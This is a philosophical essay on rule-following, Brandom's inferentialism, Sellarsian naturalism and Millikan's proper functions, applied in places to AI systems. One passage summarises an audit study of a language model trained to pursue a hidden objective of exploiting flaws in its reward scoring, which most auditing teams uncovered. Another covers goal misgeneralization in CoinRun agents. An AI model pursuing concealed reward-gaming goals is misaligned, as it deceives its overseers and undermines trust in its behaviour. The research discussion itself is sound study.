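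Suppose a woman orders black coffee every morning. She may like black coffee and choose what she likes. But her behaviour also fits an anti-rational planner, which always picks whatever the agent likes least, combined with a hatred of black coffee. For any planner p, one can define an opposite planner −p that treats each reward as p would treat its negative:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Putting −R into this planner gives back the original policy:

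(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the two explanations predict the same behavior in every possible situation. Plus and quus at least give different results for 68 and 57.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't rule out the hatred of coffee, though most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for −p and −R needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as short as the program for p and R.

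Some bad explanations may even be simpler than the true one. One has a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs π, with a reward of zero. Another has a perfectly rational planner and a reward for doing exactly what π does. Any explanation must contain enough information to produce π, and these contain almost nothing else. A true account of a person would also have to separate what she wants from the ways she fails to get it, which probably makes it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need further assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake.

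Describing an agent as a perfectly rational planner that wants to do whatever it does is very similar to the view Brandom rejects, that whatever people are disposed to do is right. On either view, nobody ever makes a mistake. The argument about preferences therefore supports Brandom's claim that dispositions don't determine standards, but it doesn't support his own account of what does.

### The coin at the end of the level

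A simpler version of the problem also occurs in machine learning when the candidate goals lead to different behaviour, but not in any situation covered by the training data. Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. Nothing else in the game gives a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

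The researchers then put the coin in random places the player could reach. The trained agent could still avoid enemies and obstacles, but it often missed the coin and went to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which happens when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. It differs from a failure of ability, such as when the agent runs into an enemy or gets stuck.

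The reward was correct, since the agent received it for getting the coin and not for reaching the wall. But "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in every training level, much as plus and quus give the same answers for small numbers. More training of the same kind would not have distinguished the two goals. In a later experiment based on the same design, *CoinRun* (2023), researchers trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, and that agent also misgeneralized.

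Langosco and colleagues found that agents went wrong less often when more of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and then trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. This agent could get the coin anywhere in the level, even in the other 80%, where it had never seen one. The training data did not logically require this, since they also fit "get the coin if it is near the end, and otherwise ignore it". Agents trained this way evidently learn some patterns more readily than others, just as people find plus more natural than quus.

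*CoinRun* also reports success with a different method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. The agent continued learning in levels where the coin had moved, without any reward information, and learned to get the coin. It could learn from these levels that the coin and the wall can be in different places, but not which one the designers wanted it to reach. If the result holds up, something in the method must have favoured the coin.

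### What looking inside could settle

CoinRun and quus both involve finite evidence that fits many rules, but they raise different questions. The designers of CoinRun had decided that the agent should get the coin, so they knew which behaviour was correct. They wanted to know which policy the agent had learned. More tests can help, such as putting a wall in the middle of a level to see whether the agent stops there. Researchers can also examine the network's internals and change parts of them to see whether the agent starts to follow the coin.

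Kripke's sceptic lets the woman appeal to any fact about her mind or past behaviour, but he would not accept this kind of evidence about her sums. A circuit in her brain that computed plus would explain why she says 125. But a brain can go wrong, and we couldn't tell from the circuit whether plus is the function it ought to compute. Kripke makes the same point about calculating machines. When a gear slips and the machine gives a strange answer, we call it a malfunction because we know what its designer meant it to do, which we couldn't tell from the gears. The standard for the machine's answers comes from the designer, and the sceptic's question then applies to what the designer meant.

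Inspection can work well when the question is only what a system has learned. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to favour whatever answers it predicted the scoring systems used in training would reward, even where those systems were faulty. They then asked four teams, who didn't know this, to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, didn't. One failure is weak evidence that conversation isn't enough, and because the successful teams also used the training data, the experiment doesn't show that the internals alone would have been sufficient. The researchers could check the teams' answers because they had chosen the objective themselves.

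## How commitments and entitlements give claims their meaning

Brandom bases his theory of meaning on the way people in conversation hold each other to what they have said. He thinks the meaning of a claim lies in what a speaker commits herself to by making it and what others may then demand of her.

### What an assertion does

Brandom compares conversation to a game in which every player has a score. The score lists the claims a player is committed to and marks which of them she is entitled to. Each participant keeps score for everyone, including herself, and no one's version is official. Brandom calls this deontic scorekeeping, from a Greek word for what is binding.

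Suppose a woman says that the bridge is closed. Wanderer's *An I without a You* describes four changes that the woman's listeners make to the score. They add the claim to her commitments, along with its consequences, such as that nobody can drive across. They treat her as entitled to the claim unless they have a reason not to, such as her having just said that traffic was flowing over the bridge. They treat other people as entitled to repeat the claim on her authority. They also hold her responsible for defending it against appropriate challenges.

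A speaker who is challenged for saying that a road is closed can give a reason, such as that she saw the barriers, or refer the challenger to someone else, such as the neighbour who told her. If she can do neither, her listeners stop treating her as entitled to the claim, though she remains committed to it until she takes it back. Listeners treat speakers as entitled to their claims by default until someone challenges them, which stops the regress of justifications that led philosophers to look for something given.

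A claim also has to have consequences. In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Brandom imagines someone who believes that cows look goofy and insists that nothing follows from it. He says a person could have one such idle belief, but if all her beliefs were idle, we would have no reason to call them beliefs. A speaker doesn't have to draw every consequence of a claim. Like a chess player who is in check without noticing, she is still committed to the consequences she overlooks.

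### Three relations between claims

Brandom uses the two statuses to define three relations between claims:

- An inference is commitment-preserving if anyone committed to the premise is also committed to the conclusion. Someone who says that a swatch of cloth is red is committed to its being coloured.
- An inference is entitlement-preserving if entitlement to the premise gives a person some entitlement to the conclusion. Dark clouds may entitle a walker to say that it will rain, but they don't oblige her to.
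- Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. A person can commit herself to the swatch's being both red and green, but she can't be entitled to both claims.

He sees the first relation as a generalisation of deductive reasoning and the second as a generalisation of inductive reasoning. Incompatibility gives rise to a further kind of inference. If Inc(p) is the set of claims incompatible with p, then:

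p entails q if and only if Inc(q) is a subset of Inc(p)

"The swatch is vermilion" entails "The swatch is red" because everything that rules out the swatch being red also rules out its being vermilion. The entailment doesn't hold in reverse, because "The swatch is crimson" rules out its being vermilion but not its being red.

Brandom holds that every entailment of this kind preserves commitment, and that every inference that preserves commitment also preserves entitlement. He says this ranking can be argued for on general grounds, but he doesn't do so in that essay. The second claim seems doubtful for inferences with many premises. A historian may be entitled to each of the thousand claims in her book, and committed to all of them together. But she knows that long books contain mistakes, so she is hardly entitled to say that hers contains none.

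### Two scores for one speaker

Rosa is telling two friends about a painting in her hall. Ines restores paintings, and believes that nobody could make the pigment Prussian blue before 1700 and that Vermeer died in 1675. Karl has no opinion about either date. The table shows how each of them scores Rosa on these claims:

- P: The sky in the painting contains Prussian blue.
- L: The painting dates from after 1700.
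- V: The painting is by Vermeer.
- D: The dealer told Rosa that it is by Vermeer.

| Move | Ines: Rosa is committed to | Ines: Rosa is entitled to | Karl: Rosa is committed to | Karl: Rosa is entitled to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rosa says that a laboratory found Prussian blue in the sky | P, L | P, L | P | P |
| 2. Rosa says that the painting is by Vermeer | P, L, V | none | P, V | P, V |
| 3. Karl asks how she knows it is by Vermeer | P, L, V | none | P, V | P, and V if she can answer |
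| 4. Rosa says that the dealer told her | P, L, V, D | D | P, V, D | P, V, D |
| 5. Ines gives the dates of the pigment and of Vermeer's death | P, L, V, D | D | P, L, V, D | D |
| 6. Rosa says that the painting isn't by Vermeer after all | P, L, D, not V | P, L, D, not V | P, L, D, not V | P, L, D, not V |

After the first move, only Ines takes Rosa to be committed to a date. Rosa may never have thought about it, but Ines can still hold her to it. Wanderer explains that, for Brandom, undertaking a commitment means doing something that entitles others to attribute it.

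The second move creates a conflict that Karl can't see. Ines thinks L and V are incompatible, so each rules out entitlement to the other. Since P leads to L, she treats Rosa as having lost her entitlement to P, L and V. Rosa's answer to Karl satisfies him because she can inherit entitlement from the dealer, but it doesn't satisfy Ines because the dealer's word doesn't remove the conflict.

Karl then accepts the two dates on Ines's authority, which changes his score for Rosa even though she has said nothing new. When Rosa withdraws V, she regains her entitlement to P and L. She can also keep D, because the dealer did tell her, wrongly, that the painting was by Vermeer.

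Rosa couldn't tell from the score which claim to withdraw. She could have kept V and argued that the laboratory had mixed up its samples. Brandom (2025), in *Reasoning and Representing*, distinguishes relations of implication from the practice of inferring, quoting the philosopher Gilbert Harman's remark that there is "no such thing as deductive inference". Rosa can use implication to see that her claims are incompatible, but she needs further judgement to decide which one to give up, for example about whether dealers make more mistakes than laboratories.

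Ines could have kept the same score while listening from the next room. Jürgen Habermas, whom Wanderer quotes, complained that Brandom's interpreter is more like a public assessing a speaker than a person the speaker addresses, who owes her an answer. The complaint has some force here, because Rosa in particular owes Karl an answer to his question, but the lists record only her commitments and entitlements.

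### The struck match

Rosa also had a way to keep both claims. If a restorer had repainted the sky in 1850, a painting by Vermeer could contain Prussian blue. Ines's inference from the pigment to the date is good, but learning of the repainting would defeat it.

Logicians call reasoning monotonic if adding premises never turns a good inference into a bad one. Deductive logic is monotonic, but most material inferences aren't. Brandom, in *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, gives the example of someone about to strike a dry, well-made match:

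1. If she strikes it, it will light.
2. If she strikes it in a very strong electromagnetic field, it won't light.
3. If she strikes it in such a field but inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that keeps the field out, it will light.
4. If all this is so but there is no oxygen in the room, it won't light.

The list could continue, with each addition changing the conclusion. Brandom thinks ordinary reasoning always allows this, and he calls reasoning in clinical medicine "resolutely nonmonotonic".

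A defender of formal logic could say that the first inference was missing the premise "other things being equal". Brandom replies that nobody could spell this premise out, because the list of possible interferences would be infinite and we couldn't say in advance what belonged on it. A general description doesn't help, since "unless something interferes" just means that the match will light except when it doesn't. He accepts "other things being equal" as a reminder that an inference is defeasible, but he doesn't think it adds a missing premise.

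The third step is a problem for Brandom's definitions. Schaefer (2016) argues in *Brandom's Account of Reasoning* that Brandom allows people to lose entitlement as they learn more but not to recover it. We may conclude that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, give this up on learning that Tweety is a penguin, and return to it on learning that Tweety has a jetpack. But if being a penguin is incompatible with flying, then on Brandom's definition commitment to the first rules out entitlement to the second, with no exception for jetpacks. The shielded match raises the same problem. To handle such cases, incompatibility would have to depend on what else a person is committed to, so that "it is in a strong field" counts against "it will light" in some sets of claims and not in others.

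### Saying what follows from what

Ines can reason from the pigment to the date without stating a rule. She treats paintings with Prussian blue as later than 1700 and corrects apprentices who don't. According to Brandom, the word "if" lets her state what she has been doing: "If a painting contains Prussian blue, it dates from after 1700." Karl can now ask for a reason to believe this and object that some skies have been repainted, and Ines can restrict her rule to paintings with the pigment in their original layer. Similarly, the word "not" lets her state an incompatibility, such as that a painting with Prussian blue in its original layer is not by Vermeer.

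This view of logical words is called logical expressivism. Logical words let people state the relations between claims that give other words their meaning. Once someone has stated such a relation as a claim, others can demand reasons for it, which is how the norms of a discursive practice become open to revision. Brandom denies that logical words describe anything or provide "a canon of right reasoning".

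In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom uses the philosopher Michael Dummett's example of "Boche", a First World War insult for Germans. People who used the word applied it to anyone German and inferred that he was barbarous and cruel. Someone who rejects this inference can't simply deny that a particular German is a Boche, because that seems to imply he is one of the better Germans. She can refuse to use the word and explain why by stating the inference it contains, "If someone is German, he is cruel", and denying it.

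She could also criticise the inference without logical words, by introducing the speaker to her gentle German uncle. Meeting him would show that something was wrong, but without a word like "if" neither she nor the speaker could say what they disagreed about. Even if the inference is stated as a conditional, a bigot may endorse it. She would then need other reasons, which rest on inferences that neither of them is questioning at the time.

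### The formal version

In *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024), Ulf Hlobil and Brandom turn logical expressivism into a formal system. Horty's (2026) review of the book points out that formal work on inferentialism typically leads to a constructivist view of mathematics, on which mathematical truth depends on proof. Brandom's version instead focuses on empirical language and on speakers who must answer reasons against their claims.

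Hlobil and Brandom start with acceptance and rejection, the attitudes that people express by asserting and denying. A set of premises Γ implies a conclusion A, written Γ ⊢ A, when nobody could be entitled to accept everything in Γ and reject A. The material inferences between ordinary sentences come first, and rules for logical words extend them. For "if" (→) and "not" (¬), the rules have these results:

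Γ ⊢ A → B if and only if Γ, A ⊢ B

Γ ⊢ ¬A if and only if nobody could be entitled to accept Γ and A together

By the first rule, "the match is dry" implies "if she strikes it, it will light" exactly when "the match is dry" and "she strikes it" together imply "it will light". The conditional therefore expresses an implication that already held.

The system gives up two features of classical consequence. The first is monotonicity, because the added premise about the field has to be able to defeat the inference about the match. The second is transitivity, which allows people to chain good inferences together. Consider this chain:

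1. She strikes the match in a strong field, so she strikes the match.
2. She strikes the match, so it will light.
3. Therefore, if she strikes the match in a strong field, it will light.

The first two steps are good, but the conclusion is false, so anyone who accepts both steps has to reject chaining as a general rule. This is a drawback, since people often reason in chains and rarely check their final conclusion against everything they started with. But chaining still works in subjects such as mathematics, where further premises don't defeat a proof. Every classically valid inference also remains good, as long as any set of premises implies each of its own members.

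The system can also represent Schaefer's recovered entitlements, because each set of premises has its own consequences. "The match is struck, in a field and shielded" can imply that the match will light, even though "the match is struck and in a field" doesn't.

### Whether two people can mean the same thing

In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue that theories of this kind make it hard to see how people could share meanings. Suppose the meaning of "Prussian blue" depends on the inferences a person makes with it. Many philosophers, following W. V. O. Quine, doubt that there is a principled way to separate the inferences that determine its meaning, such as the inference to "blue", from those that merely reflect beliefs about the pigment. If every inference counts, Ines and Karl mean different things by "Prussian blue", because only Ines infers a date from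 it. No two people make all the same inferences, so they would never mean the same thing by anything and could never really agree or disagree.

One of Brandom's two replies is that meaning depends on which inferences are correct, not on the inferences each speaker makes. When Rosa reports the laboratory's finding, she commits herself to its consequences whether or not she knows them. She needs to know only some of them to count as having the concept, as Brandom says of "green" in the proceedings edited by Amoretti and colleagues. Karl can use the same word with the same public meaning and learn more of its consequences from Ines.

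This reply answers the simplest version of the objection but leaves two difficulties. First, it needs facts about which inferences are correct, and the gerrymandering problem makes it hard to see how a community's practice could supply them. Second, whether Prussian blue in a painting shows that it isn't by Vermeer depends partly on when Vermeer died. If such facts help determine which inferences are correct, Fodor and Lepore can say that people share meanings because their words refer to the same pigment and the same painter, which would make reference more basic than inference.

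Brandom's other reply is that communication requires two people to be able to move between each other's points of view, not to share the same set of inferences. Before Rosa changes her mind, Ines can say, "Rosa thinks that Vermeer painted it", which reports the claim as Rosa would put it. She can also say, "Rosa thinks of a painting made after 1700 that Vermeer painted it." This describes the painting in a way that Ines accepts and Rosa might not. By keeping both kinds of report, Ines can work out what Rosa will infer and what she herself may infer from what Rosa says.

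Fodor and Lepore argue that similar meanings can't replace shared ones, because counting the inferences two people share already requires finding the same claims in both. Brandom's second reply partly avoids this problem, since Ines can track Rosa's claims through her words and the painting they are both looking at. The reply explains well how people with different beliefs talk to each other, but it does so by weakening the idea of shared meaning. It won't satisfy anyone who thinks communication consists in passing on an identical thought.

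### Whether everyone could be wrong

The second objection is that the model contains only the scores that people keep. Ines and Karl keep different scores, and even if everyone agreed, that wouldn't make the painting a Vermeer. Brandom accepts that a theory of meaning has to explain this. A careful speaker can have good reasons for a claim and still be wrong through no fault of her own, so we can ask separately whether her reasons were good and whether her claim is true.

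His answer is that the model lets us distinguish a claim about the world from any claim about what people are entitled to say. For example, "The swatch is red" and "I am now entitled to the claim that the swatch is red" are incompatible with different things, even though people are often in a position to make both claims or neither. "Rational beings never evolved" rules out the second claim, because then nobody would be entitled to anything, but it doesn't rule out the first. If there is no swatch and something is stimulating the speaker's optic nerve just as a red one would, that rules out the first claim, but she may still be entitled to make it.

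Brandom makes the same point with "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel." If he died in the next ten minutes, the first claim would be false, but he could still have foreseen writing the book, unless foreseeing something guarantees that it will happen. The two claims are incompatible with different things, so he can explain how they differ without relying on the notion of truth.

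The argument refutes the charge that, on this theory, "The swatch is red" is really about speakers. The claim is about the swatch, and it could be true even if nobody had ever existed to say so. But the claim gets this content from the incompatibilities that people acknowledge in practice, and a whole community could acknowledge the wrong ones. It might, for instance, treat "It is a whale" as incompatible with "It is a mammal". We would say that its members are mistaken about whales, but that judgment is part of our own score, and they could say the same about us.

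In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom argues that every scorekeeper has to distinguish between what a person takes to be correct and what is correct. Ines makes this distinction when she scores Rosa, and she can apply it to herself by treating her own past claims as she treats Rosa's. All the perspectives share this distinction, but people disagree about where it falls, and Brandom doesn't try to find a final score that would settle such disputes.

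This provides a modest kind of objectivity. Neither an individual nor the whole community has the final say about the painting, because anyone can challenge what everyone accepts. This explains why people who disagree have reason to keep asking each other questions, but to explain what makes one of them right, Ines would have to talk about the paint.

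## Whether norms can be explained by natural science

When Rosa tells her friends that the painting is by Vermeer, a physiologist could in principle describe the air leaving her lungs, the signals in Karl's ears and the changes in Ines's brain. Even a complete description of this kind would leave out the fact that Rosa had lost her entitlement to the claim. Sellars thought nobody could translate talk of entitlement into talk of lungs and brains. He also thought that people are wholly natural creatures and that science can in principle explain everything they do. His followers disagree about which of these beliefs matters more.

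### Causal and logical reducibility

Sellars's formula is that the normative is causally reducible to the natural but not logically reducible to it. Suppose Jones has borrowed twenty pounds from Smith:

- "Jones ought to pay Smith" is logically irreducible if no statement without normative words, however long, means the same.
- It is causally reducible if science can explain why people think it, say it and act on it without using normative words in the explanation.

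Jones ought to pay even if he plans to leave town and his neighbours don't care whether he pays, so the sentence "Jones ought to pay" isn't about his plans or their reactions. But his belief that he ought to pay has ordinary causes, such as his parents scolding him when he kept a friend's toy. Sellars uses such causes to explain how Jones came to believe this, without supposing that he grasped a fact about what he ought to do. Levine, in *Rethinking Sellars' Naturalism*, presents this as Sellars's alternative to intuitionism, the view that people simply grasp such facts.

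Sellars (1962), in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, contrasts two pictures of human beings. In the manifest image, they are persons subject to standards, which they may or may not meet. The scientific image explains what they do in terms of things nobody can perceive, such as particles. Sellars thinks philosophers should fuse the two images into one, as stereoscopic vision fuses two views. Scientists can in principle reconstruct biochemistry from subatomic physics, but Sellars claims it is logically impossible to reconstruct the concept of a person in this way. He says he won't argue the point explicitly.

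Sellars's solution is that "ought" does more than describe. For him, to think of someone as a person is to count her and oneself as members of one community, and to think in the form "We shall do A in circumstances C". Such a thought expresses an intention, so it doesn't add to the facts that science has to describe. In *Sellars' Metaethical Quasi-Realism*, Klemick takes the intentions behind "ought" to derive from a shared commitment to the general welfare. One could object that a gang of smugglers also has shared intentions, and that its members ought not to carry them out. Sellars can reply that the gang belongs to a wider community, which includes everyone with whom its members could have a meaningful conversation. But if someone asks whether that community has the right intentions, he has no wider one to appeal to.

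### Left and right Sellarsians

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the philosophers Sellars inspired into at least two camps, "left-wing" and "right-wing", though the labels have nothing to do with politics. Left Sellarsians, such as Richard Rorty, Brandom and McDowell, treat the irreducibility of norms as central. Right Sellarsians, such as Ruth Millikan, Daniel Dennett and Paul Churchland, treat scientific explanation as central.

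Rorty thought that a claim is justified when one's peers accept the reasons for it, and that asking whether it also matches reality adds nothing. He treated natural science as one useful vocabulary among many, and so gave up Sellars's belief that science has the last word on what exists. Brandom wants to allow that all of one's peers could be wrong. McDowell objects to the assumption that nature contains only what scientific laws cover. He thinks a child's upbringing gives her a "second nature", which lets her recognise reasons that were there before she could see them.

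Among right-wing Sellarsians, Millikan keeps norms and looks for their source in biology. Dennett treats talk of beliefs and reasons as a strategy for predicting behaviour, which works because natural selection has produced creatures that mostly do what makes sense for them. Churchland thinks that beliefs and desires belong to a folk theory of behaviour, which neuroscience may replace as chemistry replaced phlogiston theory. In a 1981 paper, he denied that the theory's normative side protects it from replacement, arguing that the theory describes patterns of thinking, some of which people happen to value.

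The camps are closer than these summaries suggest. In *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature*, O'Shea (2012) quotes Brandom as saying that the abilities needed for giving and asking for reasons are "not magical, mysterious, or extraordinary". They consist of reliable dispositions to respond to things. Brandom denies only that one could describe people as reasoning by listing those dispositions. Millikan agrees with him that norms go beyond dispositions, and her own theory bases them on the past. She criticises Sellars for deriving norms from dispositions to punish, though O'Shea thinks she misreads him.

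### What a hoverfly is supposed to do

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helps to explain why there are hearts, since animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring with similar hearts. Millikan calls pumping the heart's proper function. Put roughly, her definition is:

A trait has the proper function F if it descends from earlier copies that did F, and it exists partly because they did F.

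Millikan can account for malfunction without any social practice, because a heart or a sperm cell can fail without anybody blaming it. A heart that has stopped is still supposed to pump because of what earlier hearts did. The standard doesn't depend on what usually happens, since most sperm cells never reach an egg, but reaching one is still what they are for.

In "Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox" (1990), Millikan applies the idea to the gerrymandering problem. When a male hoverfly sees a female passing, he flies towards the place where their paths will cross. How far he turns depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. Suppose that, by chance, no female's image ever crossed an ancestor's eye at one particular speed. The ancestors' flights would then fit both the ordinary rule for turning and a rule that is the same except that males sit still at that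 speed. She argues that only the ordinary rule explains why the flights succeeded, because it follows from the geometry of catching a moving target. A male that sat still at that speed would therefore fail to do what he is supposed to do, even though no ancestor had faced the same situation.

A male can also do one thing he is supposed to do and fail at another. If he turns at the right angle to intercept a thrown pebble, his steering has worked but he hasn't caught a female.

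Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection can't distinguish between features that always occurred together. If every speck that ancestral hoverflies chased had been a female, catching specks and catching females would have helped them equally. Millikan can answer that catching specks led to offspring only because the specks were females. This answer is good for hoverflies but harder to apply to human concepts, because people use concepts for tasks their remote ancestors never performed, such as dating paintings by their pigments.

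To cover such cases, Millikan allows evolved mechanisms to pass functions on to new things they produce. The mechanism that colours a chameleon's skin has the function of matching it to whatever the animal is sitting on. On a patterned carpet, it may produce colours no chameleon has had before, and they are still supposed to match the carpet. Similarly, human learning could produce new concepts whose functions derive from what learning is for. But the function of learning is much less clear than that of the chameleon's mechanism. Millikan would have to describe it precisely enough to favour plus over quus for numbers no one will ever add.

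### A network that misses a fracture

Suppose engineers train a neural network on X-rays that radiologists have labelled "fracture" or "no fracture". After each guess, the training program adjusts the network's connections to bring its answers closer to the labels. Later the network outputs "no fracture" for an X-ray of a broken wrist. Hospital staff will call this a mistake, but the network's own training history may also provide a standard by which it is one.

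Millikan's theory can be extended to this case. The network has its present connections because training adjusted them in ways that brought its answers closer to the labels. If the labels were right, the network is supposed to output "fracture" for broken wrists. This standard doesn't depend on the network's present dispositions, which produced the wrong answer. It can also distinguish between features that always occurred together in training. The CoinRun agent fails by this standard when it runs past the coin to the wall, because only the coin earned it a reward.

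However, this kind of training repeatedly adjusts one network rather than making many copies and keeping those that do best, so it isn't selection in the biologist's sense. Anyone applying the theory has to argue that repeated adjustment is similar enough to selection, or that the network gets its function from the engineers' intentions, as a can opener does.

These two options can give different results. Suppose the radiologists who labelled the X-rays always overlooked hairline fractures. A network that also overlooks them is working properly by the standard of its training, but not by the standard of its engineers, who wanted it to find fractures. A training history can therefore set a standard that a network can fail to meet, but it may not be a standard that anybody wants.

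### Malfunction and answerability

Left Sellarsians can accept all of this and reply that malfunction isn't an error that anyone is answerable for. If a radiologist misses a fracture, the hospital can ask her why she thought the wrist was sound. She may point to something in the image, or admit that she was tired and looked too quickly. If the network misses the fracture, the hospital can only repair or retrain the network. In the proceedings edited by Amoretti and colleagues, Brandom describes a speaker who applies a concept as taking up a stand in the space of reasons. A kidney doesn't do this when it fails to filter blood, even though it is malfunctioning.

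People can also reject their biological functions. Sexual desire exists largely because it led to offspring, but a couple who use contraception aren't making a mistake. A proper function therefore doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to fulfil it. The radiologist can likewise argue that her hospital's criteria for a fracture are out of date. The normative definition requires this ability to revise standards. Having a proper function doesn't provide it, since a heart has the function of pumping but can't question whether it ought to pump.

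The right-wing reply is that defending and revising claims are also things that brains do. Papineau (1999) accepts that there are norms of judgement, which he takes to be true statements about how people ought to judge, but he thinks naturalists can accommodate them as easily as anyone else. A follower of Millikan could add that the practice of asking for reasons survived because it helped groups avoid serious mistakes. The practice would then have a proper function of its own, and the radiologist's defence of her diagnosis would be the same kind of thing as the hoverfly's turn, but much more complicated.

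This explanation would need historical evidence, and even then it would show why people ask for reasons but not which reasons are good, since a persuasive bad argument may have helped its speaker as much as a sound one. The left reply is right that having a proper function isn't enough for sapience, but it gives no reason to think that scientists couldn't explain how creatures came to answer for what they say.

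### Explaining what speakers do

The Australian philosopher Huw Price asks what natural creatures are doing when they use normative words, rather than looking for something in nature that the words describe. He calls this approach "subject naturalism" because it begins with what science can tell us about ourselves as speakers. He contrasts it with "object naturalism", which tries to find a place for norms among the things that science studies.

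O'Shea quotes Brandom's summary of the idea, which is that normative words may have no translation into scientific ones, but it might still be possible to say in purely scientific terms what someone must do to use them. Brandom praises this project without endorsing it. O'Shea also quotes an example from Millikan, "'rot' means red", where "rot" is a German word. A scientist could describe how German speakers respond to red things, and how their training led to those responses, without using the word "means". But a teacher who says the sentence to a pupil is getting him to use "rot" as he already uses "red", not reporting those responses or that training.

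Price's approach separates explaining a practice from taking part in it. But if the gerrymandering problem can't be solved, a scientific description of what speakers do will not show which rules they are following.

O'Shea thinks that Brandom and Millikan each take one half of Sellars's view too far, Brandom with social norms "all the way down" and Millikan with biological norms "all the way up". He wants to combine the halves. When a woman sees that there is a red cube on the table, her judgement has a role in inference, as Brandom says. Her use of "red" also tracks red things, because other speakers trained her to use it correctly. Her sensation of the cube depends on senses that natural selection shaped.

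Brandom has objected that putting "red" next to a name conveys nothing unless somebody asserts it. O'Shea replies that tracking was never supposed to explain assertion. He is less confident that science can explain the norms themselves, and calls that task "unfinished business".

Dionysis Christias starts from the idea that two of Sellars's views depend on each other: his expressivism, on which talk of meaning and norms doesn't describe the world, and his belief that the world ultimately consists of processes. If so, left-wing Sellarsians can't keep his view of norms and drop his metaphysics, and right-wing Sellarsians can't do the reverse.

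Negarestani holds that the distinction between reasons and causes is formal: it separates two ways of describing the world, not two parts of the world. When a man signs a cheque, a physicist can describe the path of the pen, and a lawyer can describe the obligation the man has taken on. Both are describing the same act, but neither description can replace the other.

In *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, a review of *Intelligence and Spirit*, Moynihan (2019) writes that responsibility for oneself depends on "rules explaining behaviour, rather than behaviour exhausting rules". This claim is hard to combine with a purely formal distinction, because if physical causes fully explain the movement of the pen, there seems to be nothing left for a rule to explain. Sellars's treatment of Jones suggests the answer that a person's acceptance of a rule is one of the causes of what he does.

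### Implications for an artificial reasoner

Suppose the hospital replaces its network with a machine that can discuss its findings. A doctor asks why it reported that a wrist was uninjured, and it points to an unbroken line in the image. She shows that the line comes from a faulty detector, and the machine withdraws its report.

Left Sellarsians could count this as reasoning. Sellars was willing to recognise a dolphin or a Martian as a person, provided one could think of it and oneself as belonging to a community. For Rorty, the machine's standing depends on whether other speakers accept it as one of them. For Brandom, the machine would also have to keep track of what the doctor is committed to. For McDowell, it would matter whether training had taught the machine to recognise reasons or only to produce suitable words.

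On Millikan's theory, the function of a machine's explanations depends on the machine's past. If training shaped the explanations because doctors found them convincing, their function is to convince doctors, even if they are usually true. An identical machine that came into existence by accident would answer every question in the same way, but nothing in it would have a function. Many people find this implausible. Brandom could say that the accidental machine would acquire commitments once it began to talk with others and they held it to what it said.

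Churchland's position threatens the normative definition itself. If brains don't fundamentally work by moving from one sentence-like belief to another, a machine might also be highly intelligent without doing so, and asking it for reasons could be a poor test of its intelligence.

If Price's project succeeded, it would explain in scientific terms what a machine has to do to use words like "ought" and "because", which could guide engineers. On O'Shea's view, the machine's reports would also have to track the condition of actual bones. If Negarestani is right, engineers don't have to add anything to turn causes into reasons, but they would need normative terms to say whether the machine was right to withdraw its report.

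## Acting for reasons and maximizing expected utility

A doctor who accepts that a wrist is broken puts it in a cast, and others can ask her why she did that, just as they can ask why she thinks the wrist is broken. A machine that only made and withdrew reports would lack the half of sapience that consists in answering for what one does. Brandom uses the same two statuses, commitment and entitlement, to explain both claims and actions. Economists and many AI researchers use a different model, in which an agent chooses whatever it expects to turn out best by its own preferences. The optimization-based definition of intelligence fits this model well.

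### Intentions as commitments

For Brandom, an intention is a practical commitment, or a commitment to act. Someone who intends to shut the door sets out to make it true that the door is shut, whereas someone who believes the door is shut takes that to be true already. A woman who intends to put a ball through a hoop must know what would count as success, so she needs to be able to make claims before she can have intentions. Brandom thinks we can explain reasoning about what is the case without mentioning action, but can't explain action without mentioning that kind of reasoning.

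Perception and action connect the exchange of reasons to the world. When a driver sees a red light, the light causes her to take on the commitment that it is red, which Brandom calls an entry transition. When she decides to stop, that commitment causes her to press the brake, which he calls an exit transition. Both depend on reliable dispositions, so he concludes that the will is no more mysterious than the ability to notice red things. But a car's automatic brake can respond to an obstacle without acting on an intention, just as the parrot makes no claim.

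Unlike a promise, a practical commitment is owed to nobody in particular, and the driver can change her mind with almost no penalty. But as long as she intends to catch the eight o'clock train, she is committed to leaving home before eight, and she can't also be entitled to intend to sleep until nine.

Suppose a man flips a switch to turn on the light. He acts intentionally because he acknowledges a commitment to turn it on, even if he has no reason to. He acts *with* reasons if he is entitled to the commitment, perhaps because he needs to find his keys. He acts *for* reasons if reasoning about the keys led him to flip the switch. If the light also alerts a burglar, the man has alerted the burglar unintentionally.

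### The umbrella, the necktie and the gossip

Brandom discusses three pieces of practical reasoning. Here they are as a man called Tom might go through them:

1. Only my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open it.
2. I work at a bank and am going to work, so I shall wear a necktie.
3. Repeating this gossip would hurt someone and do no good, so I shall keep quiet.

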